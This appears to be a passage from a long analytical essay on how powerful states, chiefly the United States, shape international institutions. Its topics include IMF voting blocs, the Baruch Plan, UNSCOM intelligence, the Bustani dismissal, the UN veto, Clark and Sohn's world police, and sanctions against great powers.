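But a bloc's power belongs to its leader only if the leader decides how the bloc votes. The United States has one voice in six if the six governments settle their common position by discussion among equals, but it controls the whole 86% if the other five depend on American loans and follow its instructions. The voting record would look the same in either case, so the Soviet Union would have needed other evidence to prove its claim about American control, such as threats, promises or governments that changed their position after a visit from the American ambassador.

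An institution's own rules can also create blocs. Most IMF members share a director on the Executive Board, and the director must cast all their votes the same way. In 1999 the Netherlands had 2.45% of the votes, but the Dutch director cast 4.97%. A small country that disagrees with its director might still have its votes cast for the side it opposes.

Analysts can include known alliances and quarrels in calculations of voting power, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions about who will side with whom. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* models a case in which two elected members of the Security Council refuse to vote together. Their power falls from 1.65% each to 1.50%, while that of the other elected members rises to 2.06%. Strand and Rapkin modelled regional blocs on the IMF's Executive Board. According to Petróczy's summary of their results,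 the United States stayed dominant in nearly every case, though a united Europe could match or surpass it.

### What an index can settle

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis rejected voting-power indices altogether because they ignore what members want. Leech replies that the indices are tools for designing institutions, not for predicting behaviour. His reply is convincing for a charter that must last for decades, since nobody can know who will be allied with whom in thirty years. It is weaker for an institution's first years, when current alliances are known. A Soviet diplomat in 1946 had little reason to consider a coalition of Poland and Britain against the United States as likely as any other.

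Different indices give different results for the same voting rule. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) reports that a permanent member of the Security Council has about ten times the power of an elected member on the Banzhaf index. The ratio is about 100 to one on the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a member completes a winning coalition when members join in random order. It is only 2.5 to one on the Deegan–Packel index, which counts only winning coalitions in which every member is needed and divides the credit equally within each.

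*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) distinguishes power as influence over a decision, which the Banzhaf index measures, from power as a share of the winners' spoils, which the Shapley–Shubik index measures. The Banzhaf index is the better fit for a vote on whether to punish a state or inspect a mine, because the winning side has no prize to divide. Even so, ten to one is not an exact measurement.

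Some conclusions follow from the charter alone, so they hold on all three indices and whatever the members' preferences. For example, Luxembourg's vote could never matter, a member with 52% of the votes needs nobody else under a simple majority, and the United States can block a change in IMF quotas. The indices cannot show whether an ally is free to disagree or whether officials will carry out a decision after the vote.

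An index also cannot measure influence that needs no vote. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* reports that the IMF reduced its attention to climate and gender under American pressure, and that member countries reportedly felt pressure to self-censor on climate. In 2025 the IMF also gave its second-highest post to Bessent's former chief of staff. The American share of the votes stayed at about 16% throughout.

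## Control of plants, staff and secrets

A state may get its way in an international body without winning a vote if it controls the people and resources needed to carry out decisions. Engineers run the plants, a director hires and promotes officials, and governments supply much of the information those officials rely on. In Intelsat's early years, for example, the American company COMSAT managed the satellites for all the members.

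### Owning the plants

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report and the basis of the Baruch Plan, held that control of atomic energy would depend largely on who did the work. Its consultants concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not give security. It would involve guessing owners' intentions, and they also worried about the inspectors themselves. A single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able physicists would accept such a dreary job. An inspector also could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle he had never heard of.

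International ownership was meant to reverse this disadvantage. The Atomic Development Authority's own staff would run the dangerous plants and do research, even on atomic explosives, so that they would be the first to learn of a new route to a bomb. The consultants also expected them to learn more than an auditor would when they visited a reactor that a government ran under licence, because they would come as engineers with useful advice. This argument is strong for any technical field, because a body that has to ask the leading state how a technology works cannot easily tell when that state is misleading it.

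Some Americans thought the consultants had gone too far. According to Wu, two members of Acheson's committee, the chemist James Conant and General Leslie Groves, complained that the plan put too little emphasis on inspection. John Hancock of Baruch's delegation favored more inspection instead of ownership. Acheson answered that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Their 1947 proposal showed that they objected even more strongly to ownership.

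Ownership also does not settle who the staff would be. The consultants wanted the Authority to recruit internationally and to give much weight to nationality. But in 1946 nearly everyone who had run a large atomic plant was American, so hiring only for experience would have filled the Authority with Americans. They might have served it loyally, but other members would have had few ways to check their work.

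### Spreading the plants

The consultants allowed for the Authority collapsing or a government seizing its property. They did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the country where it stood, and they expected any UN guard to be little more than a token. They therefore wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance".

If four countries each had a plant of the same size and one sent soldiers to seize the plant on its territory, the other three would have an unmistakable warning. They could take over their own plants and start making bombs at about the same time, so the first country would gain very little. The Authority would also keep its stocks small and, where it could, store them in forms unsuitable for bombs. Some recent plans to divide control of AI data centres among states rest on a similar idea.

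All the existing plants were in the United States. The consultants admitted that other nations could therefore rely only on America's peaceful purposes or on secret atomic programmes of their own. They called their country's position "hegemony" and expected it to disappear over some years as knowledge spread and the Authority built plants elsewhere. Until then the United States would have kept both the plants and the bombs, and under Baruch's stages it was to surrender the bombs last.

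In its second report, in 1947, the majority of the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the principle of spreading the plants. It wanted the treaty to settle how to distribute them, because it thought the question too important to world security to leave to the agency. This would have protected the Soviet Union, because a hostile majority could outvote it inside the agency, but it could refuse to sign a treaty that put the plants in places it objected to.

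Plants divided evenly among countries may still be divided unevenly among alliances. With one plant each in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union, no country would be ahead, but Soviet planners would surely have counted three plants against one. The scheme also deters seizure by giving every host country the means to make bombs quickly. More plants would make the balance more even but give more governments a plant to seize.

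### The Soviet objection to quotas

Another way to keep countries equal was to set quotas on how much uranium each could mine and how much atomic material it could produce. The *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), which Soviet officials drew up that November, instructed their delegation to discuss quotas without accepting them, and to use the discussion to show that quotas did not settle the main question, the prohibition of atomic weapons. A copy among Stalin's papers is marked "approved" by hand.

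The officials reasoned that a quota limits how much a country produces but not how it uses what it produces. A country with a modest quota could use its whole output for bombs, and the United States would keep the bombs it already had. An international body would also have to check the quotas, and the officials were sure it would become "a tool of the Anglo-Americans against the USSR". They warned against thinking that quotas could be a weapon against the American plan for international ownership, which suggests that someone on the Soviet side had proposed using them that way.

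This is better evidence of what Soviet officials believed than a speech at the United Nations, because they were writing for their own diplomats. But they were instructing those diplomats on how to argue, less than a year before the first Soviet atomic test, so it is weak evidence of Stalin's own motives. Somebody added by hand that the body would become a tool "in the absence of a prohibition" and while the Anglo-Americans had many bombs. Going by that wording, the officials objected to inspection by the stronger side while it remained stronger, and might not have objected to every form of inspection.

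### Headquarters and appointments

No member of the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank could seize either institution, but the United States gained a good deal from having both in its capital. Keynes had wanted them in New York, where he thought American politics would influence them less. Mikesell recalls that Keynes was bitterly disappointed when the Savannah meeting of March 1946 confirmed the American choice of Washington.

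The only open fight over substance at Savannah concerned the Fund's executive directors, who represent member governments. Keynes wanted international civil servants to run the Fund day to day, while the directors met occasionally to settle general policy. Harry Dexter White wanted full-time directors who would take part in decisions on each country's exchange rate and borrowing. Each man could claim support in the Fund's charter, which said that the directors should "function in continuous session" but also meet as often as business required. White won, and a committee proposed a tax-free salary of $17,000 for each director, which Keynes thought monstrous. It was equivalent to $25,000 before American tax, more than a member of the US cabinet earned.

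Mikesell attributes White's position to an American wish to influence the Fund heavily. A permanent board in Washington helped, because the American director could consult the Treasury on any case the same afternoon. But it also gave countries such as Belgium or Mexico a daily representative at the Fund, which Keynes's scheme would not have done. Permanent officials can have loyalties of their own, and a small country might reasonably prefer a director it helped to elect. Keynes had a national interest too, because he expected civil servants to let Britain borrow with fewer conditions. Mikesell was later unsure how much difference Keynes's scheme would have made. He thought it would have depended on whether directors kept to general rules or took positions on individual loans.

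The United States also influenced appointments. Many people had expected White to head the Fund, but the FBI had reported that he belonged to a group passing information to the Soviet Union, and the American government decided to nominate an American for the Bank and a European for the Fund. Camille Gutt, a Belgian and Keynes's candidate, became the Fund's first managing director. Gutt wanted to make Roman Horne the Fund's secretary, but US Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson told him to take Frank Coe, a Treasury official, instead.

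The United States has nominated every president of the World Bank since then, though no rule requires this. The executive directors choose the president by a majority of votes, and the American share is now about 16%. The custom has lasted because European governments have supported the American candidate and the United States has supported a European at the Fund. In 2012 Nigeria's finance minister, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, ran against the American nominee, Jim Yong Kim, and lost. The president votes only to break a tie but directs the staff who prepare loans, so the president and staff make many choices before the directors see a proposal.

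Other member countries have helped to force out an American president of the World Bank, but they then accepted another American in his place. Paul Wolfowitz, a former US deputy defence secretary, resigned in 2007 after a scandal over a pay rise for his partner, when European governments and much of the Bank's staff had turned against him.

### American intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

The United States used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq mostly in secret, whereas every member can at least see where an institution has its headquarters and who its president is. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts. Iraq hid weapons, documents and an entire biological programme from the inspectors, so they needed intelligence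 that only a few governments could provide.

Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that for nearly three years the United States had listened at intervals to the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. The inspectors wanted to know how Iraq was directing its efforts to hide weapons from them. According to The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*, the data went by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which sent some of it back to UNSCOM.

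UNSCOM's leaders knew about at least part of this eavesdropping, which began with commercial scanners. But in March 1999 Gellman reported that most of the American spying took place under cover of a different system, the remote cameras and other equipment that UNSCOM used to monitor Iraqi sites. *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, by CBS News, summarised his finding that UNSCOM neither authorised this operation nor benefited from it.

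American officials admitted collecting intelligence but defended their purpose. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), they said the information was a by-product of the search for weapons and denied that the United States and UNSCOM had worked together to help overthrow Saddam. A White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM break through Iraqi concealment. At the U.S. Department of State's *Off-Camera Daily Press Briefing* (1999), a spokesman called the sharing of information a "mundane, prosaic reality". Richard Butler, the Australian who headed UNSCOM, also rejected the charge: "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999).

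The American defence is plausible for the radio intercepts. The units that protected Saddam also helped to hide his weapons, so anyone listening for information about one would also hear about the other. The defence is much weaker for the cameras. If UNSCOM did not know about the camera operation and received nothing from it, the operation could not have been a by-product of UNSCOM's work. Gellman relied on unnamed officials and on documents, and the White House would not comment on whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM.

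Even in the operation that UNSCOM knew about, the inspectors depended on the Americans, who had all the recordings and decided which ones to return. The inspectors could not check what they were missing. Formal oversight did not help. UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had no operational control over it, as his spokesman explained at the United Nations' *Press Briefing* (1999). Russia, China and France each had a veto in the Council but could not use it to stop an operation that the Council did not know about.

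After the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, Iraq refused all further inspections. A UN panel then recommended that inspectors should, where possible, be UN employees rather than experts on loan, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council adopted this rule for UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM at the end of 1999. The rule makes inspectors less dependent on a government for their pay and promotion, but it does not provide them with satellites of their own.

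The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear sites since the late 1950s, has long depended on American technology. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that all IAEA inspectors must train at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, on instruments for measuring nuclear material, many of which were developed there. This need not make them American agents, because a radiation detector gives the same reading whoever built it, and a Russian or Chinese physicist can test it against a known sample. Intelligence is harder to check, because the recipient often cannot see the source or what the supplier has left out.

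### The dismissal of José Bustani

A powerful member that cannot control an organisation's staff may be able to remove its head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making new ones. The members reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended. Early in 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, asked Brazil to recall him. When that failed, it called for his dismissal.

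The American government accused Bustani of mismanaging the organisation's money, demoralising its staff and acting without consulting members. The organisation was short of money and had cut back its inspections, and several Western governments shared the complaints. Bustani replied that late payments, including American ones, had caused much of the shortage. He believed the real reason for the accusations was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to his inspectors and perhaps weakened the case for an invasion. American officials denied this motive, though they thought his approach to Iraq was ill-considered because disarming the country was the job of UN inspectors.

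On 22 April 2002 the member states voted by 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, so 37 of the 55 votes would have been enough. Slightly fewer than half of the delegations that took part voted in favour. The United States had one vote and no veto. Many of the delegations that abstained probably doubted the American case but did not want to risk the organisation's budget or American membership by opposing it.

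Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003, four months after the United States invaded Iraq, the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful because international officials cannot be independent if member states may remove them merely by declaring a loss of confidence. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in damages, but he did not return to his post, which an Argentine diplomat had taken over a year earlier.

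The ruling established that the members had treated Bustani unlawfully, but it did not decide why the United States wanted him out. The timing and his contacts with Iraq make his explanation plausible, while the financial trouble gives some support to the American one. Both may be partly true. For the independence of other directors, the remedy matters more than the motive, because a government loses very little if it can remove a director in April and a court objects only fifteen months later.

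### The IAEA and Iraq in 2003

The IAEA resisted the United States on a more important question, and its director kept his job. In early 2003 American officials argued that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their evidence included aluminium tubes, supposedly for machines that enrich uranium, and documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's Egyptian director, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived programme. He said the tubes were probably for rockets and the Niger documents were not authentic.

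The agency had received those documents from the United States only a month earlier. Its staff found errors that an outsider could check, such as a letter supposedly signed in 2000 by a minister who had left office more than ten years before. Depending on a member's intelligence did little harm here because the agency could test what it was given, which UNSCOM had not been able to do with its intercepts.

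The agency's experience in Iraq helped. Its inspectors had dismantled the Iraqi nuclear programme in the 1990s and kept their records, and from November 2002 they could visit sites again. They knew the Iraqi engineers and could compare old purchases with new ones. They were close to the international staff that the American consultants had wanted in 1946, one at least as well informed as any government. ElBaradei could also present his findings in public to a Council in which France, Russia and China opposed an early war. If all the great powers had agreed with Washington, he would have needed more courage, and fewer people might have listened.

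ElBaradei's report did not prevent the Iraq war. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began four days later. But the United States never obtained the Security Council resolution it had sought, and in 2004 an American-led survey found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

The American government then opposed a third term for ElBaradei, arguing that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that American officials had listened to his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats in search of material against him. The United States paid about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, but it needed other governments' votes and could not find a rival candidate. In June 2005 it dropped its opposition, and the agency's board reappointed him.

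## Enforcing rules against a great power

In 2003 the IAEA could contradict the United States about Iraq's nuclear programme, but no international body could stop the invasion. The UN Security Council can order states to act against an aggressor, but the United States can veto such an order. The great powers deliberately gave themselves this veto when they wrote the UN Charter in 1945. Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, later proposed abolishing it and creating a world police force stronger than any state.

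### How the great powers got the veto

In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, almost every decision needed the agreement of all the members present. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to 58 vetoes in its Assembly and 15 in its Council. Japan used its veto to block a resolution condemning its own 1931 invasion of Manchuria, and then left the League. The UN's planners wanted fewer vetoes, but they also wanted a council that could order military action, which made the remaining vetoes more valuable.

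James finds that the political leaders of all four planning powers (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) wanted a veto in nearly all cases, contrary to the common account that Stalin forced it on a reluctant United States. They disagreed about whether a great power should vote on a dispute it was involved in. The Americans, British and Chinese at first thought it should abstain, but the Soviet Union refused. Abstaining would have hurt the Americans and British less, because they expected many friends on the Council and the Soviet Union expected none. Stalin also resented the League's expulsion of his country in 1939 for attacking Finland.

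American leaders then began to see the advantages of the Soviet position. In January 1945 Roosevelt said he was worried that the United States might have no vote if a quarrel between it and Mexico came before the Council. At Yalta the next month he, Churchill and Stalin agreed on a compromise. A party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council recommended a peaceful settlement, but a permanent member could still veto sanctions or force against itself.

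Smaller states attacked this rule at the San Francisco conference that spring. Their leading speaker, the Australian minister Herbert Evatt, suggested that it should take three vetoes to defeat a motion. He said he did not mind a veto "in a shooting-match", where the great powers would do the shooting, but he objected to a veto on "a talking match". Forde and Evatt (1945), in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, told Australia's acting prime minister that the Soviet delegation had claimed a veto over discussion on 1 June. On 6 June an American envoy raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow, and Stalin called it insignificant and gave way.

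The great powers conceded little else. In a joint statement, they argued that nobody could expect them to take on the duty of keeping the peace and then act on decisions they had opposed. They pointed out that the elected members also had a kind of veto, since any five of them could block a decision together. The smaller states had asked who would decide whether a question was procedural, and so free from the veto. The great powers answered that the veto would apply to that decision as well.

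The American senator Tom Connally told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them. The conference committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. The only alternative was no Charter, so the vote is weak evidence that those who approved the veto thought it fair. Connally's threat was credible. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League, and President Truman later wrote that it would not have passed any arrangement without a veto.

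The number of vetoes was less fixed. France had signalled before the conference that it would not take a permanent seat, and Roosevelt had for a time wanted to give Brazil one. James thinks only the American, British and Soviet vetoes were indispensable.

### The case for the veto and its cost

Suppose that in 1948 the Security Council could have ordered action against the Soviet Union by nine votes to two. To enforce the order, the nine would have had to fight the Soviet Union, and the UN would have started the kind of war it existed to prevent. If they had refused, every other state would have seen that the Council would not enforce its orders. A great power that expected to lose such votes might also leave, as Japan left the League, and the other members would lose a place to negotiate with it.

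Connally argued instead that the United States should be able to refuse, because it would have to supply most of the troops and money. A right to opt out would have met his complaint, since this is a good reason to let a state keep its own army at home but a poor reason to let it stop other states from sending theirs.

The danger of a world war justifies only a veto over the use of force against the great powers themselves, but the veto they took also covers embargoes, investigations, the admission of new members and the choice of Secretary-General. A permanent member can use it to protect an ally too weak to start a world war, as the United States has done for Israel and Russia for Syria. The UN Charter thus exempts the five permanent members from enforcement, along with any other state they choose to protect.

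Even with the veto, the great powers lacked the confidence to set up a common force. Under the Charter, members were to promise troops in advance, and the Council would direct them with the help of the permanent members' chiefs of staff. *UNO Security Force*, a press report of March 1946, described early talk of two million men, half of them from the five great powers. The American offer would leave out aircraft that carried atomic bombs, for reasons "more political than military". By 1947 the Americans were proposing a total of 20 divisions and 3,800 aircraft, while Britain proposed 8 to 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft, according to The Harvard Crimson.

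Soviet negotiators wanted every permanent member to contribute equally, so that none would supply the largest part of the force. The Americans wanted contributions to differ, and the talks failed. Each of the five could have blocked any use of the force against itself, but they still could not agree on whose soldiers it should contain. A state that supplied most of the troops would have had most of the say in how they fought.

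The Council was able to organise one large war, in Korea in 1950, because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. It asked the United States to name the commander, and the United States supplied most of the foreign troops. When the UN forces approached the Chinese border, China entered the war. Although China had no atomic weapons at the time, it fought the UN command for more than two and a half years, and the war ended close to where it had begun. This supports the founders' fear of fighting a great power.

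### Clark and Sohn's world police

Clark, a New York lawyer, had advised the American secretary of war during the Second World War. Sohn taught international law at Harvard. Their book *World Peace through World Law* (1958, revised in 1960 and 1966) rewrote the UN Charter article by article. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* calls it a minimalist plan for world government because the new body would abolish war but leave most other matters to states.

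The plan abolished the Security Council and its vetoes and gave the General Assembly the main responsibility for peace. Citizens would elect the Assembly's members, who would vote as individuals. Seats would depend on population, ranging from one for the smallest countries to a maximum of 30 each for China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States. The United States and China would each have roughly a twentieth of the seats, although more than a fifth of the world's people lived in China.

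An Executive Council of seventeen would carry out the Assembly's decisions. The four most populous countries would each always have a seat, and eight members, including those four, would come from the twelve most populous countries. An important decision would need twelve votes, including a majority of those eight and a majority of the other nine. No country could block such a decision alone, but any four of the eight could block it together.

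*World Peace Through World Law* (1968), a review of the third edition of the book of that name, notes that this edition raised the limit on the annual budget from 2% to 3% of the members' combined output. In the book's worked example for 1980, the United States would pay about 34% of the costs but hold only a twentieth of the seats in the Assembly. In the early IMF, by contrast, its votes had been tied to its contribution.

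States would disarm over twelve years. The first two were for preparation, including a count of everyone's weapons. In each of the next ten, every country would give up a tenth of its original forces and arms, until it had only police. A UN Peace Force would grow at the same time, to between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time volunteers, with a larger reserve. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), an essay based on a study for the US disarmament agency, lists the safeguards against national control:

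- Citizens of any one country could make up at most 3% of the force.
- Citizens of the twelve most populous countries could not serve in the top command.
- The force could have no bases in those twelve countries. Sohn suggested islands such as Malta, Iceland and Ceylon.

These stages avoid one fault of the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have given up its bombs last. But equal percentage cuts leave countries in the same order of military strength until the final year. The United States had about 2.6 million people under arms in 1958. If it had cut a tenth of that number each year, it would have outnumbered the full-time Peace Force, even at the Force's maximum size, until the eighth year. Until then, only other countries' forces could have held the United States to the schedule.

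Both superpowers briefly endorsed something similar in September 1961, when they agreed on principles for complete disarmament that included a UN peace force and inspection without a veto. Baratta gives the book some credit for the movement behind this agreement. But the two governments already disagreed about inspection. The United States wanted to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, and the Soviet Union refused. A 1994 presidential directive, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?*, said that the United States "does not support a standing U.N. army".

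Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff adapt Clark and Sohn's plan in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (2020). They propose a full-time force of 600,000 to 1.2 million, with no more than 5% from any one country. They estimate that a force of 800,000 would cost about $21 a year per person worldwide, compared with $234 for existing armed forces.

### Force without a community

Niebuhr objected that a government can strengthen a community but cannot create one. He added in a 1949 essay that nations have often united against a common enemy but never merely because they feared one another. Clark and Sohn's plan depends on mutual fear. They answered that states need to share only one interest, avoiding war, and could go on competing over everything else.

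They also planned for disputes after disarmament. A World Equity Tribunal of fifteen people would recommend settlements for political disputes that a court could not decide under existing law. If four-fifths of the Assembly accepted a recommendation, it would become binding, and the UN could enforce it with sanctions and, as a last resort, the Peace Force. Their example was the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. But the settlement would still depend on the outvoted people accepting it, and many peoples have kept fighting against odds worse than four to one.

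The size of the force shows how much the plan relied on willing obedience. If all 600,000 full-time members had gone to the United States in 1960, there would have been one for every 300 inhabitants. That was roughly the ratio of police to residents in New York City, where most people obeyed the law voluntarily. A force that size would have been far too small to control a country that resisted, even one whose army had disbanded.

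Lopez-Claros and colleagues describe an international force that succeeded. In December 1934 the League sent 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers to the Saar, a territory on the German border, to keep order during a vote on its future. They never had to use their weapons. The case shows that soldiers from several nations can work together and win the trust of a population. It is weak evidence on whether such a force could coerce a great power, because Germany wanted the vote and won about 90% of it.

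Western Europe is better evidence against Niebuhr. France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952, only seven years after the war, and a wider community grew out of it. Much of the trust between the members developed after they had set up this limited institution. But they had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, as Niebuhr would have expected, and American troops protected them. A world authority would have neither advantage. Niebuhr's objection is therefore strong against an early world police force, but weaker against smaller institutions that might prepare the way for one.

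### Despotism or civil war

Kant argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarch would have to depend on fear, and the resulting "soulless despotism" would finally break down into anarchy. Rawls followed Kant in thinking that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions and peoples kept fighting for their freedom.

Part of this argument is weaker today, because India is a federation with elections and governs more people than were alive when Kant wrote. Kant was also arguing against a monarchy in which one power had overruled all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he still regarded a world republic as the ideal, though he did not think it achievable in his time.

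Rawls's version does not depend on distance. If Tibetans, Kurds or Texans wanted to leave, a world government would have to let them go or fight them. Clark and Sohn could reply that a body concerned only with armaments would give people little reason to rebel, since Texas would keep its own schools, taxes and courts. This is a good answer as long as the body's powers stay limited. But the plan also made the Charter easier to amend so that the UN's powers could grow, and a disarmed country could do little about an amendment it opposed.

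A world despotism would also lack two restraints on other tyrannies, because no foreign army could defeat it and its victims would have nowhere to flee. Even a small chance of such a despotism is therefore a serious objection to world government. But nuclear war between armed states is also a serious risk, and neither Kant nor Rawls offers a way to compare the two. Their argument is strong against a single authority holding all the world's force, but much weaker against international bodies with some force.

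### Who would command it

To guard against a commander seizing power, Sohn proposed a committee of five or seven people, preferably all from small countries, with a majority from countries outside the American and Soviet blocs. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* attacks this proposal, asking what evidence there is that a committee can command an army, why citizens of uncommitted countries would be impartial, and where small countries would find officers with the necessary experience.

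The essay also doubts that a world force could rely on its soldiers' loyalty, since soldiers usually fight for a country and the force would have none. Supporters had suggested the French Foreign Legion as a model, but its senior officers, language and purposes were French. Even so, in 1961 the French government had to disband some of the Legion's paratroopers because it feared a mutiny.

Limits on nationality would also do less than they seem to, because allied countries could fill much of the force together, just as they can outweigh equal votes by voting as a bloc. In 1960, under the 3% rule, the fifteen NATO countries could together have filled 45% of the Peace Force and the eight Warsaw Pact countries 24%. Clark and Sohn expected alliances to lose their importance once states had disarmed, but the recruits would have grown up while those alliances still mattered.

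The economist Thomas Schelling, whom the essay quotes with approval, pointed out that somebody would have to decide in advance whether such a force would respond to secret rearmament by occupying factories, bombing them or threatening a capital. Governments would then compete to control that decision as they now compete for territory and allies. Schelling also suggested putting the force inside the large industrial countries, whereas Sohn planned to base it on islands. Troops near the factories could stop rearmament quickly, but their host could surround them. Troops on an island such as Malta would be safer from the United States but less able to stop it from rearming.

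The Soviet government's draft disarmament treaty of March 1962 gave command of the international force to equal numbers of representatives from Western, socialist and neutral states, who would have to agree before acting. This would have protected the Soviet Union from a Western majority, but it would also have restored the veto within the command of a force that was supposed to work without one.

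Any arrangement for the command has to trade speed against the risk of tyranny. A single commander could act quickly against a great power but might also become a tyrant. A committee whose members must all agree avoids that danger, but a great power could block action with the help of one friendly member. Clark and Sohn's voting rules are a reasonable compromise on paper, but they never had to explain how their committee would behave in the first hour of a crisis, when one general might be ready to act while the others were still waiting for instructions.

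### Deudney's divided power

Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist, proposes an order in which states and common institutions restrain one another so that none can command the rest. He calls this "negarchy" and presents it as an alternative to both anarchy and a single ruler. He considers the usual plan for a world state, in which a government at the top gives orders to everyone below, impractical and dead as an idea.

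Deudney's main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861, which he considers neither a normal state nor a system of separate states. The union had a common government, but the states had their own militias, and the regular army was tiny, with about 16,000 soldiers in 1860. Congress, the president, the courts and the states could each obstruct the others. The union dealt with foreign powers as one country, but the federal government could not easily have conquered Virginia.

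For nuclear weapons, the idea would mean that several parties could prevent their use but none could use them alone. Britain had sixty American Thor missiles under such an arrangement from 1959 to 1963. A British officer's key launched the missile, and an American officer's key armed its warhead. An international authority could hold the second key to every country's missiles. It could stop an attack without an army that could conquer anyone, so it would pose less danger of despotism than Clark and Sohn's force. But the Thor arrangement restrained only Britain's use of the missiles, because the United States had thousands of other weapons that needed no British key. An international authority's key would likewise fail to restrain any strong state that kept a secret stock of weapons.

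The union of 1787 also ended in civil war. The division of armed force that had protected the states from the federal government helped eleven of them fight it. Deudney's order therefore lowers the risk of tyranny partly by accepting some risk of breakdown. He can answer that slavery caused the war, rather than the constitution's division of power, but other unions will have serious disputes too.

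Deudney's example of the early United States is weakest on how to restrain the strongest member. Virginia, the largest state in 1790, had about a fifth of the population and could not have defeated the other states combined. In 2024 the United States accounted for about 37% of the world's military spending. Deudney shows that Rawls's two outcomes are not the only possible ones, but he is less helpful on how to persuade a state to hand over a second key when it is already safer than its neighbours without one. One way to get that consent is for a single state to win supremacy first and design the common institutions itself.

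### Pressure short of force

An authority that cannot fight a great power might still be able to deny it trade, supplies or money. Even Rawls, who rejected world government, would let an association of peoples impose economic sanctions for grave violations of human rights. The UN cannot impose sanctions on a permanent member, because that member can veto them as well as military action, so economic pressure has to come from other bodies or from groups of states.

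The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy, a permanent member of its Council, after Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. Members stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and buying most of its goods. They did not cut off its oil or close the Suez Canal to its ships, and the United States was not a member. The League's historian F. P. Walters, whom James quotes, asked what aggressor would fear League sanctions when "the world's greatest markets were open to him". Italy captured the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions two months later.

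Britain gave way much faster in 1956. It had invaded Egypt with France and Israel to regain control of the Suez Canal, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for withdrawal. But the pound was under heavy pressure, and the United States refused to support it or let Britain draw on the IMF until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops. They had left by the end of December. Britain was a permanent member of the Council, but its veto could not protect it from financial pressure. That pressure worked largely because it came from the strongest state, and no other country could have done the same to the United States.

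Russia was better able to resist the sanctions imposed after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and stopped buying most of its oil. China and India bought the oil instead, and Russia was still fighting three years later. The sanctions made the war more expensive, but a large country that can still find buyers for its exports can bear such costs for a long time.

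Pressure has sometimes worked on the United States. In 2002 it imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them the following year. The ruling entitled the European Union to retaliate, and it prepared duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including oranges from Florida, a state that mattered in the coming presidential election. President Bush withdrew the tariffs in December 2003. This is good evidence that a court without police can sometimes change the strongest member's policy, though the tariffs had also hurt American firms that bought steel, and no vital interest was involved. The United States later blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which required every member's consent, and by the end of 2019 the body had too few judges to hear a new case.

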